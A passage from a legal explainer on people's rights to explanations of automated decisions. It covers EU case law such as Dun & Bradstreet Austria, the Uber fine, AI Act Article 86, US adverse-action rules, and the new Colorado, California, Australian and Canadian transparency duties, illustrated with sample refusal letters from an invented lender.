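Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, interpreted the provisions by their purpose. Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that person needs it to contest a decision. They also doubted that the system could be separated so neatly from the decision. They were right about models as simple as the invented lender's formula, but not about models with hundreds of features. The dispute therefore mattered most for the systems people find hardest to understand.

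### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian customer, CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more, and lost in October 2019. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could understand from this how the bureau had reached the score.

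The bureau still sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information, so CK had to sue again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the bureau should provide CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK had good reason to check, because the score the bureau had disclosed indicated very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month.

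In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in the scholars' dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. Much like Selbst and Powles, the judges reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The judges also relied on the passage in the preamble that Wachter and colleagues had considered too weak to create a right.

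The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the particular result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, however complex the system is. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, says the explanation should let the person understand which of their data the system used and how.

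Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. This allows an organisation to disclose less, but the judges objected to complex formulas because most recipients couldn't use them. Sending one gives the person no reasons they can dispute. The invented lender's formula has only three terms, so the lender could reasonably include it in a letter alongside the applicant's own figures. A bank with a thousand-page model would have to work out what mattered and explain it in words.

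The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if the bureau told CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This kind of explanation is called a counterfactual. The suggestion does not guarantee deployers that a counterfactual will be enough, because the judges were advising one national court about profiling of this kind, and a counterfactual can be true yet omit the fact that the person most needs to dispute. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that counterfactuals do not show that a decision based on a statistical inference is legitimate. That is correct about justification, but people often need less than a justification to contest a decision. A plain statement that a particular address or date of birth had lowered the score could have helped CK contest it, even if the statement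 did not justify using that feature.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If the bureau used one assessment for the phone company and disclosed a different one to CK, it must explain how it reached the one it used. Article 15 separately entitles people to a copy of their data, so that they can check for mistakes. However, the judges did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores, so a person who suspects that an explanation is false will often need a regulator or a court to examine the system.

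### When the deployer claims a trade secret

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. A deployer that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the deployer, then weighs those interests against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much the person may see.

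Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because access must be weighed against secrecy case by case and national law cannot fix the result in advance. European law is thus close to Cofone and Strandburg's argument that deployers should have to justify secrecy each time.

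Under this procedure, CK may have to rely on officials to notice a fault in a document that CK has no chance to dispute. The Vienna court had asked what rights someone like CK should have if only the judges see the protected material, but the answer left this to the balancing exercise. The procedure is also slow. CK won in 2019 and was still waiting more than five years later to learn what the bureau had to disclose.

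### What courts and authorities have required

In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos studied cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the disputes by three issues, which are the scope of the right, the content of the explanation and the balance with competing interests. An Austrian ruling of 28 May 2025 in a separate case raised all three. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit bureau denied making automated decisions, but the Federal Administrative Court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the bureau's scores when deciding whether to offer contracts.

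The bureau in that case had also claimed to hold no specific scoring data on the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent its customers a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light" rating of 2, meaning very good creditworthiness. It said its method was a trade secret, but did not identify which information was secret or give the material to the court, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the trade-secret claim and gave the bureau four weeks to explain the logic. The complaint dated from December 2018, so it had taken more than six years to enforce a right that should work within a month.

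Authorities that objected to the content of explanations have mostly found them too generic. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. Datenschutz-notizen reports that the company gave boilerplate answers to questions from people whose credit card applications had been rejected by software. The Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services industry in a circular that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that the reply must relate to the person's own case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

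In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside a ruling that had upheld an order to explain a credit score (judgment reproduced by gesetzefinden.at, 2026). A deployer can therefore still win an individual case after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but its position is much weaker if it has sent a standard letter or claimed secrecy without saying what is secret.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under these rules, over automated decisions Uber had made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. 171 drivers in France had complained through a human rights organisation, and the complaint went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

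Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, explains that these decisions were automated because no human took part in them, and significant because drivers could not earn without an account. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber breached Article 13 by not sufficiently informing drivers about the automated decisions. A message saying only that an account is inactive does not meet this duty to inform, because it leaves out the logic behind the decision.

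The authority considers that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company also disputes some of the facts. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

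The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. The published summary does not divide it between the lack of human involvement and the missing information, so Hamburg's fine, which was more than 1,600 times smaller, is a better guide to the penalty for a poor explanation. If the authority is right that Uber's decisions required human involvement, an explanation would not have made them lawful. But a driver could have learned from it which trip looked fraudulent while there was still time to show the reason for the detour.

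### Rights that apply even when a human decides

Several newer rights apply even when a decision is only partly automated. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on output from a high-risk system and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The relevant systems are listed in an annex to the Act and include those for hiring, education, public benefits and creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

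Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, the risks and the effect on the decision. They can also give their own point of view and ask for a review. The directive does not cover ordinary mortgages.

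The Platform Work Directive (2024) lets people who work through platforms like Uber ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

Spain has gone further for ordinary employees. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes a royal decree that came into force on 5 October 2026. Employers must tell each employee in writing, before the job starts, that they use automated decision-making. If the system contributes to decisions about matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, they must also explain its criteria and operating rules. Existing staff can ask for this information, and the employer has 30 working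 days to reply. The explanation covers how the system works in general, so an employee who wants to know why it gave them a particular shift will need to use another law.

| Law | What triggers the right | What the person can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | A solely automated significant decision, including a score on which another company relies heavily | Notice of the automation, its logic and its consequences, and on request an explanation of how it reached the person's result | 25 May 2018 |
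| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system, which the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though deployers can argue for later |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
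| Platform Work Directive | A decision about a platform worker that a system takes or supports | An explanation, and written reasons for the most serious decisions | 2 December 2026, through national law |
| Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 | An employer's use of automated decision-making | Notice of the system, and its criteria and rules if it affects working conditions | 5 October 2026 |

A deployer needs to check the national law that implements each directive, because some countries implement directives late. An applicant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private lender until the country has put it into national law.

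### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The start date of Article 86 is less clear than the table suggests. The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. In the summer of 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act and postpones its main rules for high-risk systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness.

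The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and impose most of the duties on developers and deployers. The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so going by the text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act, still gave that date in October.

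But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, has been postponed. A deployer can therefore argue that no system will meet the condition before December 2027. An affected person can answer that the annex already lists the systems and that lawmakers chose which provisions to delay. The affected person's reading of the dates is simpler, but the deployer can also rely on Article 111, the Act's transitional rule. If a private company's high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its present model could try to avoid Article 86 even in 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

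Someone could have the right to an explanation under Article 86 without knowing it, because deployers' duty to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to decide about them is in the part of Chapter III that does not apply until December 2027. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, calls for guidance on how Article 86 fits with other laws and for deployers to offer explanations without being asked. Until a court settles the timing, it is sensible for deployers to answer requests under Article 86. Few replies will need much extra work, since the GDPR or the credit rules often require a similar explanation.

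### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission also wants to amend the GDPR, through a separate proposal it published on the same day in November 2025 as the AI omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, distinguishes the two proposals. Adopting the AI omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR.

The GDPR proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which deployers may make them. It would also clarify that deployers can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would help lenders that take online applications, which now have to show that automation is necessary. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026. The Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected negotiations to take at least two to three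 years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025), so deployers can expect to work with the present text for some time.

### The refused applicant

Suppose the invented lender operates in an EU country that has implemented the credit directive, and refuses its applicant a consumer loan in December 2026. If nobody assessed the application, or an officer merely clicked "confirm", the decision was solely automated. Refusing a loan affects the applicant significantly, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions and owes an explanation under the GDPR. It will probably rely on the contract exception, which is harder to justify if its branches still assess paper applications by hand.

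If the officer phoned the applicant and seriously considered an exception, it is doubtful that the GDPR's right to an explanation applies. The applicant can use Article 18(8) of the credit directive instead, because the assessment involved automated processing. The applicant would then have little reason to argue about Article 86 of the AI Act, or about whether a formula with three terms is an AI system.

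The credit bureau's duties depend on what it supplied. If it only reported the missed payment, it did not make the decision, but the applicant can ask it for a copy of the record and have any mistake corrected. If it calculated the whole score and the lender relied heavily on it, the applicant can ask the bureau to explain the score. The lender should say in its refusal which the bureau did, since the applicant has no other easy way to know whom to ask.

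If a lender wrote only "your score did not meet our criteria", its letter would resemble the boilerplate that led to the fine in Hamburg. The lender could instead explain that everyone starts with 500 points, and that the applicant gained 120 for an income of €30,000, lost 80 for debts at 40 per cent of income, and lost 40 for one missed payment. It could add that the applicant would have got the loan with the same debts and an income of about €48,000. That income comparison alone comes close to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. But an applicant who received nothing else would not learn that the lender had counted a missed payment, and would have no reason to check whether it was theirs.

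## Finding out which duties apply in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Federal law makes lenders give reasons for a refusal whether or not they used a computer, but an employer or landlord can often reject someone without giving any. Colorado and California will fill part of this gap on 1 January 2027. A deployer therefore has to establish what the decision was about and which state's law applies before considering how much a model influenced the result.

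### The notice a lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers anyone who regularly extends credit. Under the Act, "adverse action" means refusing an application, closing an account or making its terms worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. Lenders have 30 days to tell applicants the decision, starting when they have all the information they normally consider. A lender that does not send its reasons with the decision must tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request them. Lenders must send the notice even if a human reviews the decision, so the European dispute over what counts as "solely" automated is not relevant here.

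A lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, according to the passage of Regulation B quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. A lender in Ohio, like one in Hamburg, would therefore have to say more than "your score did not meet our criteria".

The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't require a specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its link to repayment may puzzle the applicant. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was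 too short. An applicant given only that reason can check the date but can't judge whether the lender's rule makes sense.

When a lender combines a score with human judgement, its reasons for refusing a loan must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the invented lender automatically refuses everyone below 600, its reasons must come from the three features in its formula. If an applicant scores 610 and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the letter has to give the officer's reasons. If borderline scores are referred to an officer and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

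A refusal based on a credit bureau's report also requires a separate notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Landlords must send this notice too, and the requirement also covers reports from background-check companies. Besides the bureau's contact details, the notice must include statements that the person has a right to a free copy of the report and that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it, according to the regulatory information site RegAlert. If the decision relied on a credit score, the notice must include the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. Those factors explain the bureau's score, and the CFPB commentary says that a lender can't send them in place of its own reasons. An employer that rejects applicants with its own model and never buys a report has no duties to them under this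 law.

### Two permitted ways of picking the reasons

A refused applicant may have lost points on twenty factors, so the lender needs a way to choose the principal ones. The commentary describes two. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for some group:

shortfall on a factor = group's average points − applicant's points

The lender then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method compares the applicant with those whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other with the average of all applicants, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these, and the commentary does not require it to tell the applicant which group it used.

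Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a points table. A complex model may have no separate number for each factor to compare with an average.

### The Bureau's circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which are statements of how it reads the law. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The Bureau said that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, that they could not use a model that made this impossible, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote added that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check their accuracy, which might not be possible for some models.

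The second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders had been ticking the nearest box, and the Bureau said this was unlawful if the box did not describe the real reason. For example, if a model rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. The invented lender could make a similar mistake by ticking the sample form's "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because its formula does not use the amount requested.

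The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, and both were on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list in June 2026. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau gave general grounds for the withdrawals. It held that guidance going beyond a statute or regulation is unlawful, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance. The Bureau also said that withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but that it will not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

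The withdrawal did not remove the duty, because the circulars did not create it. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones from any lender that uses a scoring system. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons now faces less risk from the federal regulator but can still lose to an applicant who sues. However, it is hard for applicants to find out that the reasons were inaccurate.

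### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and health organisations have exemptions. The duties apply when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Clerical uses and tools that only summarise a file for a person to read don't count.

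This covers far more than Europe's "solely automated", but it can be hard to apply. If a loan officer sees a low score, reads the file and refuses the loan, even the officer may not know whether the score made a difference. The October version of the state's draft rules therefore presumes material influence if the output was about the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. This account of the draft comes from Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

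Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. That is logically correct, but only the deployer has records of what the reviewer did, so it is reasonable to make the deployer produce them. Crenshaw also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as cut-offs. The invented lender might then claim that its formula and threshold of 600 were exempt, even though they alone produced the refusal.

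A deployer must give notice before using such a system. A prominent public notice near the point of application, such as a link beside the form, is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The description must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used.

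The Act does not expressly require deployers to give reasons for the result, but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 do (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). Much like Regulation B, the draft rules require specific principal reasons and do not accept a bare reference to internal standards. They go further than Regulation B by also requiring deployers to disclose scores and inferences, together with the data behind them. One example is a tenant who has to pay a larger deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on rental history and credit score. A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply. Colorado would thus adopt roughly the same position for flats and jobs that the CFPB withdrew for credit.

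The person can ask for instructions on correcting factual errors in the data, but has no right to have a score or prediction corrected. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change it, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The deployer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could argue that a review would cost too much.

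Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the deployer normally gets 60 days to fix it before any legal action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Act gives affected people no new right to sue, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

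The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026, and the attorney general has to adopt a final version by 1 January. Business groups at the hearing asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while deployers adjust. Deployers can't count on late rules to delay their duties, because the Act's start date does not depend on the rules.

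### California from January 2027

California's rules are regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits.

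California's rules apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If an officer at the invented lender rang the applicant and weighed the whole file, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's might. For this reason, CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to raise its threshold.

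California's rules require more of businesses before a decision than Colorado's do. A business must explain which kinds of personal information affect the output, how it will use the output, what part any human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. It must give this explanation when it collects the data or earlier. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal the decision to a human who can overturn it. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability and do not discriminate unlawfully.

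After the decision, a person can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Zweifel-Keegan describes this as including the system's parameters. The answer is closer to a full individual explanation than anything in Regulation B, but the person has to request it.

Few people who are refused a loan will benefit from California's rules, because the state's privacy law does not apply to personal information governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. The rules matter more to people rejected by a large landlord or employer.

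### Attempts to stop the state laws

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act. xAI argued, among other things, that the act burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined the suit, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation. It objected that the act required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

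A magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge once the state issued final rules or passed a replacement law. The replacement came in May and drops the duty the Justice Department objected to. xAI could still challenge the new disclosure requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit might delay the new law's start. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both states.

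The suit is part of a wider federal campaign. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects it to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to a legislative framework that followed in March 2026. Only Congress or a court can override a state statute, not an executive order, so deployers should prepare for January.

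The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law, may cause more trouble for Colorado because it bars states from adding requirements on the matters that its own adverse action notice covers. A landlord who used a credit report could argue that Colorado can't demand a fuller notice. In 2022 the CFPB called this pre-emption "limited" in a published interpretation, but it withdrew the interpretation on the same day as the two circulars.

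### Should a law require only disclosure?

The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) says the new act omits this duty, as well as mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new act keeps mostly disclosure duties, along with the rights to correction and review.

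The case for the change was mainly about cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes fears that the old act would burden any company with staff or customers in Colorado and drive technology firms away. The new act mainly requires a developer to document its system's uses, limits and training data, and to give deployers the information they need for their own notices. The developer can still be liable under discrimination law for uses it intended. A better argument for disclosure is that applicants can spot errors in their own files, such as a stranger's missed payment, that an assessment of the whole system might never reveal.

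Nobody has shown how much money the change saves. Crenshaw complains that the department has published no figures on compliance costs, and argues that some of the disclosures are expensive. The draft rules require deployers to name every source of personal data, including the sources behind a data broker. Crenshaw would prefer that they name only categories, such as "public records". But a person who wants to correct a false record needs to know who holds it, and a category would not identify the holder.

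The case against disclosure-only laws is that they shift the work to the affected person, who has to read the notice, request the data, find the mistake and ask for a review. If the deployer refuses, the person can only complain to an office with less than half a full-time position for the task. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the student researcher Kerry Thornhill filed with the state in October 2026, argues that a right to review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate them. The privacy group EPIC joined two consumer and children's organisations in asking for stronger rules.

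An applicant cannot tell from their own letter whether a system wrongly refuses some groups more often than others. The 2024 act would have required deployers to look for such patterns. It is unknown how well that would have worked, because deployers would have assessed their own systems and the act never took effect. Even so, Colorado has kept a remedy for mistakes in one person's file but dropped most of its protection against systems that are unfit for use, as Idaho's care formula was.

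### What the refused applicant receives

Suppose the invented lender operates in the United States, with its figures in dollars, and refuses the same applicant in January 2027. The applicant did worse than those who just passed on all three features. Under the two federal laws, the letter could read:

> We cannot offer you a loan. The main reasons are your income, your debts relative to your income, and a missed payment. We used a report from Example Credit Bureau [address and telephone number]. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You have 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of your report, and you can dispute anything inaccurate in it.

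The lender must add a standard paragraph saying that discrimination is banned and naming the agency that enforces the ban. The applicant can now check whether the missed payment is theirs. But they don't learn that a computer scored them, or that they had 500 points and needed 600. If the payment belongs to a stranger, the applicant may spend weeks getting it removed without knowing that the corrected score of 540 would still mean a refusal.

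In Colorado, the lender can use the same letter if it adds what the state law requires:

> We refused your application because of a score that an automated system calculated from your information. This link gives the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. You can also use it to request your personal data, correct factual errors or ask a trained employee to reconsider the decision.

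The August draft would let lenders leave out the first of these sentences, but including that sentence is safer because, under the Act, a federal notice is enough only if it also meets the state's requirements. A Colorado tenant would get a risk score in the letter itself. The borrower may have to ask for theirs, and would get it if the final rules keep the October draft's provision that scores count as personal data.

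If California's rules applied to the loan and nobody reviewed the score, the applicant would have seen something like this before applying:

> An automated system decides loan applications. It calculates a score from your income, debts and payment history, and no employee reviews the result. If you opt out here, a loan officer will assess your application instead. You can also ask us how the system reached its result. We will not penalise you for using these rights.

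An applicant who did not opt out, and who asked about the refusal, could then receive this:

> Your score was 500, and we approve applications that score 600 or more. Everyone starts with 500 points. You gained 120 for your income, and lost 80 for your debts and 40 for a missed payment. We based our decision only on this score, and we will not use the score for any other decision.

Only this letter would let the applicant work out that correcting the missed payment would not be enough. Because of the exemption for financial data, a Californian is more likely to receive a letter like this about a flat than about a loan.

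## Telling the public which systems are in use

Refused applicants receive letters after a decision. Some laws also make deployers tell the public which systems they use, even if they have refused no one. Australia puts this information in privacy policies, Canada publishes an assessment of each system's risks, and the United Kingdom keeps a central register. These duties help only if deployers comply, and researchers who looked for the information have often failed to find it.

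### Privacy policies in Australia

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The Act covers federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), explained the test for this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (May 2026). The duty applies if an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The program must use personal information about the individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to affect their rights or interests significantly, for better or worse. Refusing or failing to make a decision also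 counts as a decision.

A decision can be covered even if a person makes it in the end. *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, by the law firm HopgoodGanim, summarises the regulator's September 2026 guidance, which lists relevant factors including how much the decision-maker relies on the program's output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program is built into the process. If an AI tool recommends staff bonuses and a manager approves the amounts, the employer may still have to disclose this. The guidance also counts a spreadsheet with automated formulas as a computer program, so the invented lender could not avoid disclosure by calculating its scores in one.

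The policy has to list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds to which it contributes. The invented lender might write:

> A computer program decides most personal loan applications without an employee taking part. If an application is close to our pass mark, a loan officer decides after considering the program's score. The program uses your income, debts and repayment history.

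A refused applicant who found this paragraph would know which records to check, but not their score, the pass mark or which of the two routes their application took. HopgoodGanim adds that organisations generally don't have to disclose exactly how an algorithm works. A welfare agency running Robodebt could therefore have listed tax data and debt decisions without mentioning that it averaged people's incomes.

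The federal duty gives people no right to request information or contest a decision, and organisations don't have to notify anyone individually. The OAIC calls the duty less onerous than Western Australia's law. Since 1 July 2026, bodies covered by the Western Australian law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

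The federal duty applies to any decision made after the start date, even if the organisation was using the program before then, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, may leave out many older systems. Deployers also need to check software they bought from others, and Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) advises them to map every program that plays a part in their decisions.

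According to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026), an organisation can face a penalty of up to A$66,000 if its privacy policy lacks the required content, even if no one has complained or been harmed. On 3 December, the OAIC announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers (OAIC, 2026). These notices can't have been for missing descriptions of automated decisions, because the duty to include them had not yet begun.

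### Published risk assessments in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal institutions that use a system to make or support decisions about people. It does not cover provincial governments or private companies. Before putting a system into use, an institution must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, safeguards and likely effects on people's rights, health and finances. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, for effects that are brief and easy to reverse, to level IV, for permanent effects.

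The level determines what else the institution has to do. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, describes level I as requiring only basic transparency and a means of recourse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. In addition to the institution's duty to the public, the directive requires it to give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached a decision.

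The scoring gives institutions some room to lower a system's impact level. The questionnaire produces one score for impact and another for safeguards, and an institution that gets at least 80 per cent on safeguards has 15 per cent taken off its impact score. A system that scores 55 per cent on impact would be at level III, which begins above 50 per cent, but the deduction moves it down to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards are good, but the institution is reporting on its own safeguards.

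Since the directive was amended in 2023, institutions have had to publish the assessment and the findings of peer review before launching a system. This lets lawyers and journalists object before anyone loses a benefit. Peer review is also the step most likely to have caught a formula built on bad data, like Idaho's. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive.

In November 2025 the Canadian government added a register of its AI systems, which covers more kinds of system than the directive but requires less information about each. Its fields include a system's name, description, status, developer and data sources. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. These systems can still affect the public, since an official could use an internal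 tool to rank applications.

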